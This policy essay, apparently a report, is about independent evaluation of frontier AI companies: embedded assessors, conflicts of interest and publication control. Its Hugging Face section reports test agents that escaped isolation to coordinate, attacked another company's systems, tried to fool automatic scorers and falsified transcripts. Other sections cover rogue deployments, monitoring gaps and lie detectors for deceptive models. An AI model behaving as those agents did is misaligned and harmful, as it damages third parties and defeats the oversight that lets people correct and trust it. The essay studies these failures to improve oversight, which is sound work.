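Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes an important objection in its title. An auditor with full access can still draw the wrong conclusion if her method doesn't measure what she thinks it does.

Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on models instructed to deceive, then tested them on other kinds of lie. With 3,000 transcripts and all six hidden layers, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on the new ones. In one of the new tests, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model lied by picking an answer it didn't believe. The detector for Llama scored 0.49 and the one for Mistral 0.47, no better than guessing. Both had done better, at 0.57 and 0.56, when given the word probabilities but no hidden layers.

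The researchers suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. The detectors never saw that instruction, but the models had read it, and it may have left traces in the models' hidden layers. A model that deceived people on its own initiative would have no such instruction. An auditor who relied on one of these detectors could truthfully report full access to the hidden layers and a score of 0.99, but that score should not reassure her readers that the detector would catch unprompted deception.

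Biologists learn to check whether a measurement supports the claim based on it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recalls that her graduate school's journal club asked of every paper what the researchers had measured and which claims that supported. In one of her examples, a treatment is claimed to suppress the production of a protein because a test shows that treated cells contain less of it, but the cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* similarly advises policymakers to compare what someone claims about an AI system with what they tested, and to check whether the test supports the claim.

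Developers can make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than the one before, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Cotra doubts that today's tests can settle much about the risk of losing control of AI, and thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on that risk even a few months ahead.

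None of this justifies giving evaluators less access. A poor method is no better when used from the outside, and evaluators often can't develop a good one without seeing inside. But it does mean an evaluator's report should explain what she did as well as what she was allowed to see. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose both, as did more than 100 people who signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published in September 2026.

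Developers could also help evaluators find out which evaluation methods work. The researchers found the lie detectors' weakness because they had a second set of lies with known answers. Marks and colleagues did something similar when they built a model with a fault that they knew about but the teams did not. A company could supply more models like that, with various faults, for evaluators to practise on before they judge one that it intends to release.

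## What happens when evaluators work inside an AI company?

An outsider who wants to question a developer's staff, read its logs or test the software that monitors its AI agents will usually have to work at the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment, and defines it as one in which independent evaluators get the same access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents as its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. This is a higher standard than ordinary employee access, since many employees never need to see the developer's training data or safety tests.

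The paper, from the policy research organisation GovAI, is mainly about the risks that arise when a developer uses its own models to write code, run experiments and help train later models. A company may use a model this way long before releasing it, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Testing the finished product won't reveal much about this internal use.

### Five claimed benefits

Charnock and colleagues think the main benefit is that a company can safely show evaluators more of its secrets. Visiting evaluators can work on the company's laptops in its offices, whereas remote evaluators need login details that work over the internet and that someone could steal.

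Evaluators on site can also study risks that depend on how the company works, such as which agents can reach the model weights and whether anyone reads the warnings about those agents. Testing a copy of the company's systems remotely would be less reliable, because the real systems change constantly and remote testers would struggle to tell whether the copy was accurate. On-site evaluators can ask the person who built a system about a surprising answer. They may find a weakness before it causes an incident. If an incident happens anyway, they can start work sooner because they already know the systems and have signed the legal agreements.

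Most of these benefits come more from the deeper access than from working on site. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could in theory have the same permissions while working remotely, but expect they would learn less about the organisation.

### What it costs the company

Evaluators working inside a company may overhear conversations and see things outside their remit, and they can't help remembering some of what they learn, such as how engineers approach a problem, after they leave. The paper suggests supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, and barring them for a time from joining a competitor. If the ban is strict enough, an evaluator might be less likely to take secrets to a rival than an employee who can move there directly.

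Evaluators may also find something embarrassing or legally awkward, and confidentiality agreements don't always keep such findings private. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, only companies that agree to them take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything awkward would be pointless.

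The remaining drawback is the time this takes. The company has to vet the visitors and answer their questions, but evaluators probably give up more time, since everyone they send has to put other work aside.

### Seven choices

Before an assessment starts, the company and the evaluators have to settle seven questions.

| Question | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
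| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | All three at least |
| How do they gather information? | Testing systems, talking to staff, reading documents | All three |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | By occasional invitation, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If they can't stay continuously, on a schedule and after serious events |
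| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them all in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government if they fail to act |

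The three sources of information are useful partly because evaluators can check them against one another. For example, evaluators might read in a document that a safeguard passed its tests, find through their own testing that those tests were too easy, and learn from an engineer why nobody had tried harder ones. But staff may move sensitive discussions somewhere evaluators can't see them.

A fixed stay is easier to plan, but the parties have to choose its length before the evaluators understand what they are evaluating. When the stay ends, they may have to drop a promising line of inquiry. The company may also change its models or monitoring soon after they leave. Evaluators who stay permanently avoid both problems but may grow too friendly with their hosts, so the paper suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

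Occasional invitations to evaluators are the easiest to arrange but the least reassuring, because a company can issue them when it expects favourable findings. Unannounced visits would show evaluators the company on an ordinary day, but they would be hard to organise at short notice and might require the company to pause a large training run.

### Inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

Other industries already have outside inspectors on the premises. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently inside American banks with assets over $500 billion. Some senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. The European Central Bank requires banks under inspection to give inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to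 the relevant systems.

These examples are good evidence that a company can host inspectors without losing control of its secrets, but weaker evidence that evaluators at AI companies will have the same effect. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work for public authorities with legal powers, and a plant or bank can't make them leave. They also check against detailed rules, while OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

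### One person at Anthropic, questions for four companies

The record of on-site work at AI companies is short. In March 2026, METR published the results of what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several previously unknown gaps, and METR thought some would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious ones.

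This is encouraging, because a single visitor found real problems in less than a month. But an Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, and there was only a tentative plan to repeat it. METR's public account didn't include an agreed procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a problem, or any check of how well Anthropic's staff responded to what the monitoring flagged.

METR included these findings in a much broader study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it published in May and which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. Each also answered a detailed questionnaire about what its models could do and how it used and monitored them. Only the Anthropic exercise was an embedded assessment, but the study drew on far more confidential material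 than ordinary outside tests do.

METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run by themselves without any human knowing or permitting it. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

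The report assessed companies instead of individual models, which makes sense because the same agent is more dangerous at a company that keeps poor track of its computers. METR found that the four companies differed in how thoroughly they tracked computer use, but it tried not to invite comparisons between them, so readers can't tell which company most needs to improve. Any participant could also have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR said the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

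### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at its offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Cotra had argued that outside evaluators should work like scientists and publish their evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three found.

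The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Its makers estimated that they had accidentally made about 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible to complete in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many went ahead even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

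The Decoder had reported that the agents' goal was to steal the answers to their tests. After reading the agents' reasoning, the investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better wouldn't help much against agents that are trying to trick the scorer.

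The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out what was missing, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They write that their understanding deepened substantially on each return visit. On the last one, they discovered that they had misread a name that appears throughout the agents' messages. A report published after the first two days would have been much less reliable.

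But the investigators couldn't run experiments on the model behind most of the attack to find out under what conditions it would act that way again. They could only read what it had done. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted so that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

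Another problem was that most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had cheated on METR's tests and was also behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. One of the analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described an attacker's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

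The records were also imperfect. The investigators estimated that the records covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity, and that agents had falsified something in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small and obvious. They looked for subtler ones and found none, though they would have missed a good enough forgery.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the bad behaviour. The investigators concluded that it had, because the impossible tasks encouraged the agents to cheat. That is probably correct, but it's also convenient for OpenAI, and the agreement excluded several less convenient questions: whether the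 incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. So the report is good evidence about what happened in those few days, but weak evidence about whether it will happen again.

The case supports two of the arguments for embedding evaluators. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, but METR and OpenAI didn't agree on the terms of the investigation until July 29. Evaluators who already worked at OpenAI could have started sooner. And Apollo Research argues that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI never intended to sell the main model, so an evaluator who tested only products might never have seen it. Several researchers told the investigators that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at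 least May.

Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI had reported monitoring more than 99.9% of its internal traffic, yet its monitoring had not covered the tests that led to the attack. A company can report such a percentage honestly and still have a dangerous gap, so an evaluator needs to see which activity is unmonitored.

### Monitoring at OpenAI, acceleration at Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, had spent three weeks testing the monitoring with deep access to OpenAI's systems, and they found gaps. OpenAI has since written, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. (Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.)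 The review describes the system as it stood on July 21, so readers can't use it to judge OpenAI's current monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another test by METR.

Both reviews of monitoring found gaps. They covered two of the companies that have been most willing to let outsiders look, so we can't infer how good monitoring is at other companies. But a company that has tested its monitoring only internally probably shouldn't be very confident in it.

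AI companies increasingly use their models to help build better ones, and if this speeds up progress enough, people may have too little time to notice and fix problems. On November 5, METR published its next report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used the company's internal data to estimate how fast its models were improving. On well-specified tasks, they were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

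In August, Anthropic discussed AI-accelerated progress in a risk report, which METR said understated the acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for such progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

Outsiders can check very little of METR's estimate, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That may well be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement on a difficult question, which Cotra had hoped to avoid. METR's willingness to contradict the August report makes its judgement easier to trust. However, Anthropic had less reason to resist this finding than it would a finding of, say, poor security, because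 fast progress is partly good news for a company about to sell shares. NPR reports that the assessment worried people in the field and led to calls for new regulation.

### Two pledges

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised to give a team of evaluators continuing access to the company, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

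Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might have little effect. Evaluators could still get too little access or too few resources, or decision-makers could ignore their conclusions.

Anthropic chose Accenture to supply its embedded team. As described, the arrangement matches Amodei's pledge quite closely, and the five-year plan suggests a long-term placement. Accenture has less of a track record in this kind of work than METR, which will continue its own risk assessments of Anthropic. The arrangement is too new to judge by its results.

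### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI started with several smaller projects. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with it.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
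| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

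These projects are much larger than the earlier visits. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate the four claims about subversion that it had earlier said developers should be able to make (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will use saved versions of the model from different points in training to look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. An evaluator who saw only the final version might miss behaviour that appeared partway through training and then became harder to see.

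*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in detail the terms on which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will work inside OpenAI. Its staff will spend six weeks there from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the findings in full. Transluce takes no payment for the work.

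Many AI safety researchers think this falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. That rule seems likely to discourage the employees an evaluator would most want to hear from, those with concerns they haven't raised with their managers.

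OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. One of its managers, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the American government. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, finds that claim plausible. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and fears the company is retreating from it. He still welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. He considers the assessors well chosen, although he thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than evaluation.

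The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it has little reason to understate what its host has given it. The first phase can still be useful, because METR can search a training run for misbehaviour without reading Slack, and Apollo can learn a lot from training records without freely choosing whom to interview. The restrictions hinder evaluators more when they are looking for problems that nobody has written down. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

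## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it evaluates?

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes to return in 2027 with broader access, which requires OpenAI's agreement. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is assessing, which is a conflict of interest. Such a conflict doesn't prove that an evaluator has softened her report, but it may affect her judgement without her noticing.

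Companies can influence evaluators through fees, future access, job offers and control over what the evaluators publish. The best evidence is about fees and comes from other industries.

### Paying for your own audit

In most industries, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Clients who want a clean report look for lenient auditors, so a reputation for leniency brings in work.

Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million per assessment, and each favourable report gives her a 90% chance of another contract. She can expect nine more contracts (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If one harsh report cuts her chance of the next contract to 50%, she can expect only five, even if all her later reports are favourable. An honest but harsh report therefore costs her $4 million in expected revenue, four times her fee, without any threat from the client.

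The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict when the companies they rate pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

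### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and her three colleagues tested whether changing these incentives would make auditors more honest. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial Indian state that has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Auditors visit a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the regulator.

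The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

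The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Ordinary system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
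| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Second-year fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The repeat measurements, called back-checks, tested for the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that back-checks were possible but not when they would happen. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invented readings on ten visits would have about an 89% chance of being back-checked at least once. Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

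In the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported that plants met the pollution standard 29% of the time. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. The changed system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported more truthfully at plants where the researchers had assigned it than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

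About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the changed system. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as having a plant's electricity cut off, for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also think the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

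### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's ordinary audit system already had certification, a limit on how long an auditor could serve the same plant, and penalties for false reports. AI policy proposals often recommend similar safeguards. The experiment suggests that these safeguards may achieve little while the company still chooses and pays its evaluator.

The back-checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. Two competent chemists who test the same wastewater should get similar results, so a large difference suggests one of them made a mistake or lied. AI evaluators have no agreed measurement for most of the risks that matter. For instance, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted cheating.

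A biased AI evaluator could choose slightly easier tests, stop looking a little sooner or describe a worrying result more gently, all without falsifying anything, and she could defend each decision on scientific grounds. So the incentives may matter even more in AI than in Gujarat, and their effects are harder to detect.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, dozens of audit firms and a regulator that could shut a plant down. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and most give evaluators access voluntarily. A developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse to cooperate.

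### Free access and the hope of more

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens, which are credit for running them. Tokens are less of a temptation than cash because they can't be used to pay salaries, but they can be worth a lot, as they were in the Hugging Face investigation.

Access to models may tie METR to AI companies more strongly than the tokens do. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. All 12 reports on OpenAI or Anthropic models were done in partnership with a developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. If American developers stopped cooperating, METR could still test their models after release, but not before, and it would not see confidential evidence. An evaluator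 that wants future access is therefore in much the same position as one that wants future fees, as in the example of the $1 million contracts.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators are still willing to criticise the companies they evaluate. METR publicly said that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its work, and Anthropic still plans to work with METR. In February 2026, Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed human baselines on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. Nine months later, OpenAI invited Apollo to work inside the company. On the day it published the GPT-5.3-Codex findings, Apollo also said it had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although a favourable one might have pleased Anthropic.

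But these companies chose to work with METR and Apollo, and we don't know which assessments never happened because a developer expected a bad result. Developers can also turn evaluators away. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute in September 2026. Public funding doesn't guarantee independence either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the American government's testing centre have been informally reporting to the White House.

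### Jobs, marriages and shared donors

Evaluators and AI companies recruit from the same small group of people. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been close-knit and that former employees are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has trained a frontier model does know where its problems are likely to be, but that knowledge doesn't justify having them judge a former employer alone, or while hoping to go back.

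In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman examines who funds the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Many of its members have received money from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Some of these donors have also invested in AI companies. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member organisation, was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later ran the AI programme at a philanthropic group.

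Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if charities with similar ties to BP and Shell funded the organisations that evaluated those companies. He expects the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He replies that the public has to be able to trust the whole arrangement, whatever individuals' intentions are.

He quotes METR's test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. By that test, he is right that these ties matter. But he only documents the ties, and doesn't compare the findings of evaluators who have them with those of evaluators who don't.

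The donors' influence could also bias evaluations in either direction. A donor with shares in an AI company may want reassuring reports, but many people in this movement give money because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Evaluators they fund might exaggerate that danger or pay too little attention to other harms. Longino's worry about shared background assumptions applies here, since evaluators who agree about which risks matter are unlikely to notice what they have all left out.

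### A standard for independence

After Bak-Coleman published his criticisms in November 2026, people involved in the forum referred him to its standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Its checklist includes questions about particular ties, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors, and evaluators can publish their answers with their reports. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI.

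Bak-Coleman answered in December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He complains that the roughly 19-page standard doesn't draw on the large literature about conflicts of interest in other fields, and that it leaves obvious gaps.

The AEF-1 checklist's question about employment covers only current jobs, so it misses a recent job or a new job offer. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the four years before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman found a person who had left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's completed checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

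Bak-Coleman also notes that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company's AI-driven acceleration. METR could truthfully answer "no" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. His source is the disclosures section of METR's report, so METR apparently told readers more than the checklist required. That reflects better on METR than on the standard, since readers shouldn't have to rely on an evaluator to volunteer such information.

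AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a rival of the developer from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in April 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds its stake. The investment could still give Goodfire a reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, and it could give OpenAI a reason to worry that its secrets might leak.

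Bak-Coleman imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an organization that evaluates AI. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a much better-paid job there. Bak-Coleman says that none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of these conflicts. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers them all, but the evaluator decides what is relevant.

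Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The checklist could ask about jobs, consulting and offers over the past four years, including those of close relatives. Bak-Coleman also cites a policy from American heart specialists that would be useful in a small field. Experts with a relevant tie to a company can discuss a medical guideline but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. A former OpenAI employee could similarly help design tests of OpenAI's models and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

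### Who decides what readers see

Even an evaluator with no personal conflicts of interest can mislead the public if the company edits her report. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators at the time could publish freely about tests they ran on a released model, but needed approval to publish results from before its release. OpenAI also said it had the final say over which excerpts of their reports went into its system cards.

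In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had nonetheless sought significant control over publication. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

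The companies worried most that evaluators working inside one company might take its secrets to another. This fear is reasonable, but a fact about how a model works can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. For example, a reader may need to know which activity a company fails to monitor, while the company may fear that attackers or rivals will use that information. The evaluator then has to argue for each sentence with the company, whose cooperation she needs.

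*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that one source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract stating that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, developers can accept much looser terms than those they had sought.

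The arrangements still vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | What the evaluator can do | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Write its own report and state whether restrictions affected its conclusions | Read the report first, request cuts, and block results about internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Publish its findings and explain the limits on its work | Cut confidential information, and decide whether to confirm what staff said |
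| Established evaluators at Anthropic | Choose their methods, findings and what to publish, according to Anthropic | Withhold sensitive evidence, as it did from METR's November report |
| New evaluators at Anthropic | Draft a report | Review and approve it |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI requires attestation before Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff say. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that OpenAI's monitoring failed for a week, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof, perhaps from the logs. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally.

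This protects OpenAI from an engineer's careless guess, and it may make Apollo's report more accurate. But the company also decides whether to confirm an embarrassing truth, and it controls much of the access Apollo would need to establish it another way. Apollo could reduce this problem by publishing how often OpenAI declines to confirm something, if its agreement allows that.

Apollo Research considers its right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, soon complained publicly, saying in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale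 think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Apollo complained less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the project, so the hope of future access evidently didn't stop it from criticizing the company. But being free to complain doesn't give Apollo the access it thought it had been promised.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

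The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. NPR reports that he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

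Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers sent and which rules applied. Both accounts may be partly true, because Korbak could have been the right person to talk to METR and still have shared something he shouldn't have. Whoever is right, other employees may well conclude that talking to evaluators is risky. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

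### What would make evaluators more independent?

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion.

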